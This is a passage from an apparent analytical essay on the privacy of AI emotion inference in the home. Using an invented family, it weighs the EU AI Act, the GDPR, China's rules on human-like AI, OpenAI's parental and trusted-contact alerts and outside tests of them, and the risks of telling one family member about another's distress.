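Ana also can't limit her consent to her own data, because a recording of the kitchen includes everyone who makes a sound in it.

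The maker could ask for everyone's consent instead. That might suit three adults who share a flat, but in Ana's kitchen it would give every visitor a veto over a device the family uses all day. Even a plumber would have to read a privacy notice before starting work. Requiring consent would also be stricter than the rules people follow with each other, since Dana doesn't ask Ruth's permission to notice that she sounds tired.

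Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a standard that doesn't rest on consent alone. It holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. *Privacy across the boundary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the five parameters that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition on which the information passes). Changing any one of them can break a norm.

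Suppose Dana sighs while she comforts Leo. Mia hears the sigh, knows that Leo has been crying for ten minutes, and forgets the sigh by dinner. If the speaker labels the sigh "irritated" and its maker stores the label, Dana is still the sender and the subject, but the other three parameters have changed. The recipient is a company, the information is a judgement about Dana instead of a sound, and the company keeps it. Dana may accept that the speaker picks up her voice without accepting that it should work out her mood, so an inference needs its own justification even where a recording has one.

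The theory depends on settled norms, and there are few for machines that infer moods. Norms also vary between homes. For *Unplug, Mute, Avoid*, Alorini, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 16 smart-speaker users in Riyadh and Jeddah to keep notes and mark maps of their homes, then interviewed them. People unplugged the speaker, muted it or stopped talking to it, depending partly on who shared the house and how its rooms were laid out. Only three of the 16 were women, although the researchers expected privacy norms to differ by gender.

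A norm can also be unfair. If most employers monitored their nannies, monitoring would become normal. Nissenbaum therefore asks whether a norm serves the purposes of its setting. A nanny who is trying to look patient for a device has less attention for the child, so monitoring her mood could serve childcare badly even if every employer did it.

### What surveys show about the norms

Researchers can measure privacy norms by describing many flows of information and asking people how acceptable each one is. *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 1,731 American adults that covered 3,840 flows, each a different combination of device, information, recipient and condition. The survey took less than six hours and cost $2,800. Zhang and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing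 that acceptance depends heavily on who receives the data and why. Before selling a product that infers moods, a maker could use the same method to ask how acceptable it is to share them.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 412 users of home assistants in China and interviewed 40 of them. They asked how risky it would be for different kinds of data to travel various distances and reach various recipients. Perceived risk jumped when data left the home network, and again when it passed from the service provider to a third party. Both jumps appeared across types of data and demographic groups. Promises to anonymise the data did little to reassure people, especially about third parties, because many doubted that companies would keep those promises.

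These results describe the people who use the assistants, so they are a poor guide to Dana's interests. For Ana, the edge of the home network separates her family from strangers, but Dana may worry most about her employer, who is already inside it. Survey answers can also differ from behaviour, since people often say they worry about privacy and then accept the risk for convenience.

### What domestic workers fear

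The closest evidence on people in Dana's position is *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 18 domestic workers in the UK. All 18 had encountered AI-driven cameras or speakers in an employer's home and used smart devices in their own.

Some live-in workers disliked crying-detection cameras more than ordinary ones. They feared employers would use the alerts to time their responses to a child. A log of Leo's crying could be used to time Dana in the same way, so an inference about one person's distress can become evidence about another person's work. One worker described a camera that turned to face her while she held a crying baby. She felt such devices were "watching what kind of person I am".

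Some workers had a different worry about smart speakers because they had come across the stored voice histories or names of previous workers. "If her name is still stored, what about mine?" one asked. Some employers also wanted workers to monitor what the children, mostly aged 6 to 12, said to the speaker. These workers had to intrude on a child's privacy while wondering what the same device was recording about them.

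He et al. conclude that the domestic workers in their study gave largely nominal consent to surveillance. Several felt unable to refuse intrusive monitoring because they might lose their job or visa, or an agency might blacklist them. Contracts drafted by agencies mentioned "CCTV" or "security systems" but not AI features or how long the employer would keep the data.

Many of the same workers saw advantages in cameras. Footage could show that they had done their work well, or settle a dispute when a child remembered something differently. These advantages depend on having a record of what happened. A clip of Dana comforting Leo might clear her of a complaint, but the label "irritated" records only a classifier's output, and nobody can check it once the sound is gone.

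The interviews can't establish how common any of this is. He and colleagues did not interview employers or agencies, or inspect the devices, so the study is stronger evidence of what workers feared than of what employers did. The cameras also detected babies' crying, but no participant described a device that labelled her own mood.

### How owners think about everyone else

In *Is it always watching?* (2025), Bell, Kwesi and colleagues took the buyer's perspective, interviewing 19 American adults in 2024 about a home robot that recognised faces and voices, adapted to its users and moved around the house. They had invented the robot by combining the features of five real products, but told participants that a company wanted feedback on it.

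Most participants ("most" in this study means 55% to 75%) had little concern about a robot they would use themselves, but most had a privacy or security concern if its main user would be a child. Most were comfortable buying one for an older relative, although few were old enough to be that relative. About half worried that a shared robot would leak their information to others in the household, but only a few mentioned the privacy of bystanders. People were therefore most relaxed when they imagined being the owner, and Ruth's robot would probably come from someone who imagined themselves as its owner.

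A few participants disliked the idea of a robot inferring things they had never told it. Bell and colleagues recommend that makers treat inferred emotions like any other personal data, by showing when the robot is inferring them and letting users review them, delete them and turn the feature off. The study did not test whether these controls work, and user controls do little for Dana if only Ana can open the app. One of the UK workers had a similar problem at home, where only their father could manage, delete or share the family's recordings.

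### What a parent can decide for Leo

Parents routinely make decisions for five-year-olds. Ana can reasonably allow a robot to detect Leo's crying and play a song, because she can see whether it helps and stop it if it doesn't. Her authority comes from his interests, so it is strongest for things that help him now and much weaker for a record that someone might use when he is old enough to decide for himself. Leo's own reactions count too, and if he puts a blanket over the robot every evening, that is a fairly clear refusal.

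The record could also be large and mostly wrong. If a speaker labeled 20 of Leo's utterances a day until he turned 18, it would produce about 95,000 labels. At the error rates and the 2% base rate used earlier, it would label him sad about 10,750 times, and about 10,000 of those labels would be mistakes. Someone who saw them on a chart could wrongly conclude that he had an unhappy childhood. The error rates come from acted adult speech, and machines also have trouble with children's faces, so the actual figures for a child could differ a lot.

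An assistant Leo uses at 15 might inherit such a history and treat him as fragile. A parent might want it as evidence in a custody dispute, or an insurer might try to buy it. Leo could hardly dispute an entry about an evening when he was five, because he wouldn't remember it. Better accuracy would solve only part of the problem. Children normally outgrow their tantrums because other people forget them, and even a correct record would prevent people from forgetting.

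US law leaves part of this record unregulated. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act restricts the collection of data from children under 13, but Bell and colleagues point out that it doesn't regulate data collected about them. The company collects data from Leo when he asks a robot for a song, but it learns about his mood from Ana when she tells the robot that he had a terrible day. Bell and colleagues warn that a shared robot's sensors could also pick up information about children without collecting it directly from them.

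### What Mia can decide herself

At 14, Mia can understand that a smart speaker might infer her mood, and she would prefer to keep some moods to herself. A reasonable rule would require her agreement as well as Ana and Tom's. Ana and Tom could forbid emotion inference, as they could forbid an app, but they could not impose it on Mia against her wishes.

A parent might object that a teenager in trouble could refuse the system that would detect it. But on the earlier assumptions, few "sad" labels would be right, so if Mia couldn't refuse, she would give up her privacy every evening for very little protection. Whether parents should receive alerts at all is a separate question.

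How the law treats Mia's age depends on where she lives. She is too old for the US children's law to cover her. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a child can consent to an online service's use of their data at 16, but member states may lower that age to as low as 13. Mia could decide for herself in some EU countries, while in others the company would need a parent's permission. These age limits are better suited to a child who signs up for a service than to one who is only doing her homework near it.

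### What counts as emotion recognition in the EU

The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition cover less than the name suggests. Under the Act, an emotion recognition system is one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data results from technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. The table applies the examples and reasoning in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* to Mia.

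| What the assistant does | Is it emotion recognition? |
|---|---|
| Detects that she is whispering | No, unless it uses this to infer an emotion |
| Infers from her voice that she is sad | Yes |
| Infers from her voice that she is tired | No, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Infers from the words she types that she is sad | No, because the text is not biometric data |
| Infers from her typing rhythm that she is sad | Yes, because typing rhythm is biometric data |

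A chatbot that concludes from three months of messages that Mia is miserable therefore falls outside the definition, even though her words may reveal more than her tone. A program that uses only the words in a transcript of her speech probably does too. The line between sadness and tiredness is also hard to draw, because the same flat voice can suggest either. A maker might relabel "sad" as "low energy" and claim that the rules no longer apply. The Commission has tried to prevent one such relabelling by including systems that detect an "angry attitude".

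Speech models that adapt to tone without producing a label, such as Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic, are harder to classify. Their makers could argue that a model that answers a flat voice softly is matching a sound, not inferring a feeling. A regulator could reply that softening an answer to suit a sad person requires inferring that the person is sad, even if the model produces no label. Marketing may affect the outcome, because under draft guidance from the Commission, high-risk uses count as part of a product's purpose if the company presents it as broadly useful and doesn't exclude them, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

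### Why Ana has no duty to tell Dana

Since August 2, 2026, deployers of emotion recognition systems have had to inform the people exposed to them. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 50* requires the information to be clear and to arrive no later than the first exposure. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says the duty covers later analysis of recordings as well as live analysis. It also says the deployer doesn't have to state the purpose, so a notice could tell Dana that a system was inferring her emotions without telling her why.

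In *AI systems for biometric categorisation and emotion recognition*, Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, recommends fitting the notice to the place, the length of exposure and the people concerned, including children and older people. By that standard, a paragraph in an app would not be suitable notice for Leo.

None of this binds Ana, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. The Act doesn't require her to tell Dana, Ruth or a dinner guest that the speaker in her kitchen reads their emotions.

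The exclusion doesn't cover the maker. The European Commission states that an emotion recognition system intended for personal use is still high-risk, so its maker must manage risks, control data quality and allow for human oversight. But the EU has postponed those duties to December 2, 2027. Mayer Brown adds that systems already in service by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. A speaker that Ana bought this year could therefore remain exempt as long as its design stayed much the same.

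The maker might owe Dana a notice as a deployer, because one company can be both provider and deployer. The Commission defines a deployer as whoever is responsible for the decision to use a system and for how it is used. A company that analysed the family's moods on its own servers to improve its products or choose advertisements would struggle to argue that this use was Ana's. Companies that fail to inform people can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

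### Whether the workplace ban protects Dana

The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban is partly meant to protect people who have little power to object, such as Dana. Ana's kitchen also appears to qualify as a workplace, because the Commission interprets the term to include any space where people carry out tasks assigned by their employer, whatever their contract.

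The ban applies only to providers and deployers, and Ana is not a deployer as long as her use is personal. Dana could argue that employing someone is not purely personal, particularly if Ana checks the speaker's labels to judge Dana's work. But the Commission associates professional activity with regular economic gain, or with a business, trade or occupation, and Ana pays for childcare rather than earning from it. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

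The ban therefore probably doesn't cover a family speaker that incidentally picks up Dana's voice. Her case would be stronger if Ana used the speaker to monitor her, but a court would have to settle it. If an agency that employed Dana installed the same system, the agency would be a deployer and could not justify it by concern for her well-being, because the Commission does not count general stress monitoring as a medical or safety reason.

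The Commission expects makers to exclude banned uses in their terms and to act if they learn that a customer is breaking them. This would help Dana only if she found out about the labels and someone reported Ana. The workers in He and colleagues' study wouldn't have even that protection, because they work in the UK, where the EU's ban doesn't apply.

The ban would cover any inference about Mia's emotions from her voice if her school required her to use the assistant for homework, but not if Ana put it in the kitchen.

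Lawyers also disagree about exactly what the ban covers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the ban mentions emotions but not intentions, and concludes that it is narrower than the Act's general definition. The Commission reads the ban as covering both. On the narrower reading, an employer's system that inferred from Dana's voice that she was planning to quit might be legal.

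### What data protection law requires of the maker

The GDPR applies alongside the AI Act and has no exception for text. It also has a household exemption, but under the recital that explains it, companies that provide the means for household processing must still comply. The maker therefore needs a legal basis for processing Dana's voice, and Ana's consent can't supply one. The maker must also collect only the data it needs, use it for stated purposes, delete it when no longer necessary, and respond when Dana asks for a copy.

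The GDPR gives extra protection to certain kinds of data, but an inferred mood may not be among them. The Commission points out that the GDPR, unlike the AI Act, defines data as biometric only if it allows or confirms someone's unique identification. The label "sad" on an unidentified voice may therefore get only ordinary protection, though "depressed" could count as health data and get extra protection.

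He and colleagues note that UK data protection rules require employers to tell domestic workers about monitoring and explain its purpose, though participants in their study rarely saw this happen. Dana might get more protection from privacy law than from rules written specifically for emotion recognition.

### Technical measures and how they fail

Analysing speech on the device instead of on a company's servers deals with the first jump in Zhang and colleagues' survey, since the sound never leaves the home. It also limits what hackers or advertisers could get from the company. But Dana is hardly better off if Ana can read the results. The device could also still upload the emotion label, which is much smaller than the recording and reveals more than most people would want to share. Nobody in the family could easily check whether it did.

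A maker could instead limit emotion inference to people who have agreed to it and recorded a voice sample. But to leave Dana out, the system has to compare her voice, like everyone else's, with the samples every time she speaks. The GDPR specially protects biometric data used for this kind of comparison. A careful design would discard the result at once, but it would still make mistakes. If Dana speaks 500 times a day and the system mistakes an unknown voice for a family member's 1% of the time, it will attribute about five of her remarks to the family every day. Overlapping voices could cause more errors, and the system would need new samples from Leo as he grew.

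He and his colleagues recommend guest and bystander modes that restrict recording, turn off AI analysis or shorten how long the device keeps data. But someone has to switch the mode on. Ana might remember when friends come to dinner and forget about Dana, who is there every weekday and no longer seems like a guest. If Dana switched it on herself, Ana might ask what she was hiding. It would be safer to leave emotion inference off in shared rooms unless the people there choose to turn it on, although someone who hasn't agreed could still walk in later.

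Visible signals would at least let people know they are being monitored. He and colleagues criticise vague status lights and notices that appear only in an app, and suggest a sound when analysis begins and a display at home that lists the active sensors and AI functions. Employers should not be able to disable these signals. But Dana couldn't tell from a "recording" light that the system is also inferring her mood. A speech model that responds to tone continuously may have no separate moment of inference to signal, so an accurate light would stay on throughout every conversation. A signal also gives Dana no power to refuse, so she would still have to work around a system that she knows is inferring her mood.

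Storing nothing is the most effective of these measures. A promise to store nothing has to cover recordings and transcripts as well as emotion labels, because the company could run a new model on an old recording years later and infer emotions nobody looked for at the time.

Deleting data afterwards is a weaker substitute. He and colleagues propose that devices automatically delete or anonymise a worker's data when the job ends, and let people other than the account holder inspect and delete data about themselves. The system would first have to know which data was Dana's, which again means identifying her voice. If only Ana could make the request, she might read Dana's history before deleting it.

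Storing nothing can also hurt the people it protects. Dana, for example, would lose a recording that might clear her of a complaint. A maker could discard every emotion label immediately but let a person save the sound of a particular incident. Leo and Mia might be on that recording too, and they might not want Dana to have it, whatever her reasons for keeping it.

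## Telling one family member about another's distress

A smart speaker that keeps no data can still reveal what it infers to someone else in the family. If it infers that Mia is upset, it could alert Ana's phone and delete its data a second later. Ana, at work, would then know something that Mia had not chosen to tell her.

Disclosure is much harder to correct than the speaker's other responses. If a gentler voice annoys Mia, the speaker can drop it in the next sentence. But once Ana has read a message about Mia's distress, the speaker can't take it back, and a second message withdrawing the first might worry her more. She might ring home, question Mia in front of Dana or search her daughter's room. Even if she does none of these things, she will probably listen to Mia differently at dinner. If Mia finds out that the speaker told her mother, she has a reason to keep quiet near the speaker,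 and perhaps near her mother too.

To alert Ana, the speaker also has to predict how she will react. Mia can correct the speaker if it responds to her and has misread her mood. But the result of alerting Ana depends on whether Ana is patient, frightened or angry, and on whether she is the reason Mia is upset. A kitchen microphone provides some evidence about Mia's mood but hardly any about Ana's likely reaction or her part in the distress.

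### OpenAI's alerts to parents

OpenAI has documented its alerts in more detail than most companies have. The alerts are based on what people discuss with ChatGPT, not how they sound. They work only if a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts, which requires one to send an invitation and the other to accept it.

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes the company's original process for alerting parents. Software checks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews what it flags. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone alert, unless the parent has opted out.

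OpenAI widened the triggers in 2026. *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) added alerts about accounts that the company has deactivated over violent threats or acts. In a July update, OpenAI described these alerts as narrow and excluded fiction, gaming, political discussion and general anger. In August, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) added eating disorders as a trigger.

According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, reviewers check every concern about self-harm or disordered eating before an alert goes out, but the process for deactivated accounts may differ. The parent learns the type of concern and may get advice on where to find support. The alert doesn't include the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff can't provide it either.

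Mia's flat voice while she does her algebra would meet none of these conditions. Even a company that reads a teenager's words and has people check them doesn't notify parents of ordinary sadness.

### Adults who choose their own contact

Since May 2026, adults have been able to name someone for ChatGPT to notify. Unlike the parental version, the feature described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) lets the user choose the recipient, who has a week to accept, and warns the user before sending any message.

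If software detects a worrying conversation about suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their trusted contact. It also encourages the user to contact that person directly and suggests ways to start the conversation. Reviewers then decide whether to send the alert, and OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that if the user gets no warning, the conversation won't go to reviewers and the contact won't be notified.

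The contact learns only that suicide came up in a concerning way. The sample message also includes a warning that the system may have misunderstood and that the message may not reflect how the person feels now. That warning is useful because the contact may read the message hours after the conversation.

OpenAI's page on parental controls doesn't describe a similar warning for teenagers, so Mia could learn about an alert from her mother's expression. She also can't use Trusted Contact, which is only for adults, and can link her account to only one parent or guardian at a time.

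Both systems treat each account as belonging to one person, but families often share accounts. Suppose Ana has named her husband, Tom, as her contact and leaves ChatGPT open on the family tablet. If his daughter Mia types that she wants to die, Tom could get a message naming Ana, and he might check on his wife instead of Mia. This mistake would be more likely with a shared speaker, which would also have to work out who was talking.

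### What happened when testers tried to trigger alerts

OpenAI admits in its announcements that some alerts will be mistaken but gives no error rates. The available evidence comes from outside testers, who can count missing alerts more easily than false ones.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) had adults use a child's account while the researchers watched the linked parent's inbox. Conversations about physical harm produced the most alerts, though not consistently. Conversations about fraud, hate speech, malware and privacy violations produced none, but OpenAI had not promised to report them. Some alerts followed prompts about pornography, although the company's 2025 announcement had not listed it as a reason to contact parents. A teenager who agreed to link accounts thinking that alerts covered self-harm could find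 that they also revealed questions about sex.

That study preceded the changes of summer 2026. A larger test, *ChatGPT for Teens*, covered the period before and after the August launch. It came from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media.

In one part of the test, researchers created more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linked each to a parent's account. They played four invented teenagers, who spoke explicitly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder from the first few exchanges. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none produced an alert.

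In another part of the testing, testers used two accounts over several weeks. Before the launch, they sent 990 prompts from the first account. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of these warranted a crisis resource such as a helpline. The parent received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. On the second account, used after the launch, 251 of 450 prompts warranted a crisis resource. The parent again received two alerts, both within an hour of the testing on those subjects, but neither gave the time of the conversation.

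The headline of Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) makes the system look worse than it was on the second account. A parent doesn't need 251 messages about one child. Alerting the parent soon after the first serious disclosure matters more, and the system did that fairly well on the second account, poorly on the first, and not at all on the new accounts.

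The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history, not on how serious a conversation is. OpenAI disputes the test, and in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a spokesperson suggests that much of it may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. The company told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before they can send alerts. Some of the new accounts had been linked for less time than that, but others had been linked for longer and still sent no alerts.

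Account history is only one possible explanation. The accounts that produced alerts had also been linked for longer and had paid subscriptions, while the new ones were free, so the test can't separate the effects of these differences. Whatever the cause, a mother who links accounts because she is worried about that night can't rely on getting an alert before morning.

OpenAI told Tech Times UK that the delay comes from identity checks, which are meant to stop a teenager's account from being linked to the wrong adult or a "bad actor". The checks are a good reason to wait, but they can't establish whether a verified parent is safe.

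The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* didn't test ChatGPT's voice mode, so its results are weak evidence about a spoken conversation in a kitchen. The report discloses that the institute's funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates, although the institute keeps editorial control.

### Missed emergencies and false alarms

In its 2025 announcement, OpenAI argues that alerting a parent by mistake is better than staying silent. Whether it is right depends partly on how many alerts would be mistaken, and a rough calculation can show what determines that number.

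According to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Suppose the same were true of 100,000 teenagers with linked accounts. Suppose also, using invented rates, that the software flags 90% of those in crisis and 1% of the others, and that reviewers then approve 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones.

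| | Teenagers in crisis | Other teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Using ChatGPT that week | 150 | 99,850 |
| Flagged by the software | 135 | 999 |
| Parent alerted after review | 122 | 100 |

Reviewers would raise the share of correct alerts from 12% to 55%. But they would have to read the private conversations of about 1,000 teenagers who were not in crisis, and they would still wrongly dismiss 13 who were in crisis.

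This could be a fair trade-off for most families. A hundred households would have a frightening evening, but 122 would get a chance to help a child in danger. The trade-off would be much worse with a "sad" label from a smart speaker, because the label is less accurate and few sad teenagers are in danger.

The table assumes that teenagers behave the same whether or not they know about the alerts. If a third of those in crisis stopped mentioning it, the software would flag 90 of them instead of 135, and alerts would reach the parents of 81 instead of 122. The 50 who kept quiet would also miss any helpline number that ChatGPT might have offered. Neither Ersoz and colleagues nor the institute studied real teenagers, so their tests can't measure this effect.

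Hiding the alerts from teenagers would avoid the problem only until a parent received the first one. According to Tech Times UK, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Futurism that ChatGPT would assure a teenager discussing suicide that it wasn't going to tell anyone. If a parent then got an alert, the teenager would have good reason to distrust the next offer of help, even from a person.

### When the parent is the danger

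Amara, one of the institute's invented teenagers, is 14, like Mia, and lives with an abusive father. Her mother is dead. In the test she asks for help with a plan to end her life, and one of the sample messages reads, "If you contact my dad he will def kill me right now."

The institute counts ChatGPT's not sending an alert as a failure for all four teenagers. For Amara, this may have been safer than messaging her father, but it didn't get her the urgent help she still needed from someone.

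Her case shows what is missing from the earlier rule for deciding when to act, which asks only how likely a reading is to be right. An alert also depends on the person who receives it. Let p be the probability that the teenager is in danger, and q the probability that the recipient would help. Let B be the benefit of a helpful reaction, H the harm of a bad one, and C the cost of a false alarm. Then:

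expected gain = p × [qB − (1 − q)H] − (1 − p)C

Suppose B is 100, H is 300 and C is 5. If the recipient is 95% likely to help and the reading is 55% likely to be right, the expected gain is about 42. If the recipient is only 50% likely to help, the expected loss is about 57. That loss would rise to 100 if the reading were certain to be right, because the alert would definitely expose a girl in danger to a parent who might hurt her. With these numbers, an alert isn't worth sending to anyone less than 75% likely to help, however accurate the system is.

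The numbers are invented, and no company could calculate q for a particular father. But Amara has a good idea of it, which is a strong reason to ask her.

OpenAI's system gives her few ways to use that knowledge. She could refuse to link her account, but then nobody would get an alert. If she has already linked it, she can unlink it at any time, but OpenAI will tell her father. This is a sensible precaution for most families, because a teenager in crisis might unlink the account to avoid being stopped, but it means Amara can't opt out without another disclosure to her father.

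Doctors and therapists have long dealt with this problem. They commonly explain to a teenager at the start what they will keep private and what they may have to share, such as a serious risk to someone's life. When they do share something, they usually tell the patient first, unless that would increase the danger, and disclose only what is needed. Under the 1985 *Gillick* ruling, a child under 16 in England can consent to medical treatment without a parent if she understands it well enough. Doctors normally keep such consultations confidential.

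If a therapist suspected that Amara's father was abusing her, the therapist would contact child protection services, not him. OpenAI's human reviewers might notice the same thing in her messages, but its help page lists no one they could notify instead of him. In 2025 the company said it was working out when to contact emergency services, for example if someone's life was in immediate danger and it couldn't reach a parent. That example doesn't cover Amara, because OpenAI could reach her father.

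A chatbot can't entirely copy the therapist, who has met Amara, can ask follow-up questions over weeks, and has legal duties and colleagues to consult. A teenager might also invent an abusive parent to avoid an alert. A reviewer who couldn't tell whether the abuse was real would do better to involve a child protection service, which can investigate, than to choose between alerting the father and alerting nobody.

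### What China requires

China legally requires some disclosures. Its measures on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026 (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). They apply to services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction.

According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), users must give their age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact when they sign up. If a user shows extreme emotion, the provider must generate calming content and encourage the person to seek help. If the provider detects a threat to life, such as suicidal intent, or a major loss of property, it must intervene and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact.

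The measures therefore treat strong emotion as a reason to talk to the user and only serious danger as a reason to tell someone else, which is roughly the right division. But the law firm's summary mentions no exception for a guardian who is causing the danger. The duty about property has a similar weakness. It could help Ruth if a stranger were tricking her out of her savings, but not if the relative she had named as her emergency contact were stealing them.

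Providers must also let parents receive safety alerts, see summaries of how their child uses the service, block particular characters and limit spending. How much a summary reveals depends on its detail. Ana would learn little about Mia from "forty minutes on Tuesday", but "talked about feeling lonely at school" would disclose something Mia said in confidence, even though there was no emergency. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes the earlier draft as referring to summaries of chat records for some services. Latham & Watkins describe the final version as covering the child's usage, which may be narrower.

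The draft also required a human to take over the conversation if a user clearly brought up self-harm. The scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger's sudden arrival in a seemingly private conversation could make things worse. Latham & Watkins does not list this requirement among the final obligations.

The measures exclude services that don't involve ongoing emotional interaction, such as customer service, factual questions and answers, work assistants, education and scientific research. They would probably cover a robot that keeps Ruth company but not a speaker that explains algebra to Mia, even if she told it during a lesson that she wanted to die.

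Many products offer both practical help and emotional interaction. While the rules were still a draft, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed that a system counts as interacting emotionally if it shows any two of three signs: it recognises emotion, the result affects its replies, and it has a structured, empathetic style. By that test, a homework assistant that recognised sadness in Mia's voice and softened its answer could fall under the rules while helping her with an equation.

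Providers that endanger someone's life and cause harm can be fined up to 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. Authorities can also order a provider to stop the service for serious violations. These penalties could push companies to alert guardians too often, since Latham & Watkins mention no specific penalty for a needless call.

California's approach relies less on telling relatives. Its law requires companion chatbots to refer users at risk to suicide-prevention resources and lets people sue for damages, according to Singer and Sheehan. A referral lets the person decide who finds out, but it doesn't help someone who ignores it. Singer and Sheehan noted in February 2026 that nobody had tested either approach at scale.

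### A partner who asks how Ana sounded

People might also want to know about someone else's mood when there is no emergency. Suppose Tom comes home and asks the smart speaker, "How did Ana sound today?" He may be wondering whether to cook dinner. But a controlling partner could ask the same question to check whether she had been crying, or had sounded happier while he was out.

Coercive control is a pattern of behaviour, such as monitoring, isolating and threatening, by which one person dominates another. It has been a crime in England and Wales since 2015 when it occurs between partners or close relatives and has a serious effect on the victim. The abuser may need no technical skill to get past protections against hackers, because he may have set up the speaker himself or insist on knowing Ana's password.

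The speaker can't tell from Tom's question whether he is a considerate husband or a controlling one. It doesn't need to, because refusing does little harm to a considerate Tom, who can ask Ana himself, and denies a controlling Tom a way to check her answers. The speaker should therefore refuse to report anyone's mood to anyone else in the family, even when Ana, the account holder, asks about Tom.

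A domestic AI should refuse in the same way every time someone asks how another family member is feeling. If it usually answered "She sounded fine" but one day said "I can't discuss that", the refusal would reveal her distress. A plain reply such as "I don't report how people sound" reveals nothing about that day, provided the app doesn't show the same information on a chart.

A system can reveal someone's distress without being asked about it. If Tom overhears the speaker greet Ana in the evening with "I hope you're feeling better than this morning", he learns that she was upset and that she may have talked about it. A playlist called "For hard days" on the kitchen display could do the same. It is safer for the system not to remember moods, because it would otherwise have to check who else was present before every personal remark, and it would sometimes be wrong.

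Ana should also be able to turn the feature off without the system notifying Tom. OpenAI notifies parents when a teenager unlinks an account, but a similar notice between adults would be dangerous because a controlling partner could treat turning the feature off as defiance.

China's measures offer some protection because they bar providers from sharing a user's interaction data with third parties without explicit consent or another legal basis. This protection is clearest when each person has an account. On a shared speaker, Tom could argue that the data is partly his. Even Ana's explicit consent might mean very little if she gave it under coercion.

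### Ruth's children and the daily report

Ruth's children have a more sympathetic request. They worry about her and would like a short report each evening on how she has been. A companion robot could easily produce one, and it might reassure a son who lives too far away to visit.

Her children would learn very little from the report, however. Suppose Ruth speaks 100 times a day and sounds sad twice. At the error rates used earlier for acted voices, the robot would detect 38.3% of her sad remarks and mislabel 10.8% of the others as sad. It would label her sad about 11 times, and all but one of those labels would be wrong. On a day when she sounded sad four times, it would label her sad about 12 times. Chance alone would change the daily count by about three in either direction, so her children could not tell a bad day from an ordinary one. Even if she sounded sad 20 times, the count would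 rise only to about 16, because the robot would miss about 12 of them.

They would probably still react to it. A son who saw 14 on Wednesday after 9 on Tuesday might ring to ask what had happened, and Ruth would have to explain a difference that the robot had produced by chance. She might also start hiding her sadness to stop the calls, as Hartmann and colleagues warned.

Even an accurate report to Ruth's children would intrude on her privacy. She is an adult and may not want them to know that she cried on the anniversary of her husband's death. Their concern for her doesn't entitle them to know, just as her concern for them wouldn't entitle her to reports on their marriages.

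Ruth's children may mainly worry that something will happen to her and nobody will notice. A fall detector addresses that more directly than a mood report. They could also agree with Ruth that she will message them each morning and one of them will ring if she doesn't. She would decide what to say, and a missing message would be a clearer sign of trouble than a rise from 9 to 14.

If Ruth developed dementia, she might no longer be able to send the message or explain what was wrong. The case for telling the people who look after her about lasting changes, such as several nights of distress, would then be stronger. A carer who can help with the distress needs that information more than a relative who can't. It would be best to ask Ruth beforehand who should be told.

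### Asking, choosing a contact and telling the person

The AI could reduce the harm of an alert by asking the person before sending it, letting them choose who gets it, and telling them what was sent. These safeguards protect against different problems, and each fails in some of the cases above.

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Asking first | A false alarm, or a message to the wrong person | The person can't answer, or isn't free to |
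| Choosing the contact in advance | An automatic message to a dangerous relative | Someone controls the choice, or the relationship has changed |
| Telling the person what was sent | Secret monitoring and errors nobody corrects | The message has already done harm |

Asking the distressed person first is best when there is time. If Mia wrote something worrying, a chatbot could say it was concerned and ask which adult she would want told. She might explain that she was quoting a song, or choose to tell Ruth herself. Trusted Contact comes close to this by encouraging users to reach out to their contact before OpenAI does. In Elmer and colleagues' trial, people were likewise more likely to seek support after agreeing it would help than after rating their distress highly.

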